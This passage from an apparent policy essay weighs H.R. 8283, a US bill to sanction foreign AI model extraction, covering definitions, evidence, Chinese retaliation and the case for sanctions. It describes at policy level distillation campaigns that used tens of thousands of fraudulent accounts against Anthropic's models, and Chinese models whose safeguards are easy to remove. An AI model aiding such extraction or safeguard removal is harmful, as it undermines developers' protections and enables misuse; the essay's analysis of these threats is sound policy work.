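No American purchasing rule can reach foreign armies or criminals. The House committees found a Chinese military tender from July that required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in the autumn. A ban on weapons work or malicious code is meant to stop later users like these.

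A limit on hosting might inconvenience some criminal users. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so if American cloud companies refused to run it, a small criminal group would have to find a foreign host or rent machines without disclosing their purpose. The limit would not affect models that can run on a laptop. Its legal basis is also uncertain, because export rules generally exclude published information, and published weights are arguably informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. According to Just Security, blocking a Chinese laboratory would also raise "hard questions" for American companies that have built products on its freely licensed models.

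The November report's recommendations mostly concern these users. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) counts twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and systematic testing of Chinese models. One group, headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up only about one of the twelve pages of recommendations. A separate bill, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A good American alternative might persuade Airbnb to switch, but it would not affect someone who chose a Chinese model because its safeguards were easy to remove.

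### Research, evidence and retaliation

The most common criticism of H.R. 8283 is that it relies on terms of service. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) argues that these terms vary between companies and change often, which makes them a poor boundary for federal sanctions. The bill excludes training that follows the developer's terms, so a customer with permission to distil is safe. But the developer sets those terms, and could make lawful research sanctionable by changing them.

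As introduced, the bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person or organisation that carries out a model extraction attack, not only those in China and Russia. Anthropic's usage policy forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. A Canadian university that did this for a small research project would seem to fit the definition. The State Department would be very unlikely to name it alongside Moonshot on a public list, but a cautious university lawyer might still tell the researchers to stop.

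何 reports a proposal to narrow the definition so that it requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source work and safety research. The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic has described, which used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It would exclude the university and any company that opened an account honestly and then broke the no-competing-model clause. That seems an acceptable limitation, since the dispute with such a customer is mostly commercial.

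Attribution is a harder problem because the evidence comes largely from developers that compete with the accused companies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation in July while urging tighter export controls. 何 wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the attackers list. But the bill forbids the State Department to reveal a developer's confidential information without permission, so a company could be listed without learning why. The government could publish a summary without exposing the developer's detection methods, and the errors in September's joint advisory are a good reason to insist on one.

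Just Security counters that the required assessments would improve on the present record, which consists mainly of corporate disclosures. It acknowledges that this record doesn't show how heavily any particular laboratory relies on distillation. Investigators with intelligence sources and legal powers could find out more than Anthropic can from its own logs.

China's government rejects the accusations. In April its embassy in Washington called them "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to SC Media. China can also carry out the countermeasures its commerce ministry threatened in September. In 2025 it answered American export rules with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended several of their measures that November. The White House's decision not to list DeepSeek suggests it takes the risk of escalation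 seriously.

### The case for acting

The argument for sanctions starts from the distillers' incentives. Just Security contends that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing by it, and that private defences can't change this. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), which proposes changes to protect legitimate research, also argues that existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws are probably too weak for industrial-scale extraction. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that distillation lets China get around the chip controls by copying models instead of training its own.

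Just Security also defends the bill for making sanctions optional. A president who can delay a penalty, or withdraw it when a laboratory changes its behaviour, can use it to bargain. But the president could also trade the penalty for something unrelated, such as a calmer summit, and a laboratory that expects this has little reason to stop distilling. The threat would be more credible if the government first sanctioned resellers outside China that supply fraudulent accounts, since retaliation is less likely there. Many of these resellers depend on American cloud companies and payment services, and unlike the laboratories, they would have no business left without access to the models.
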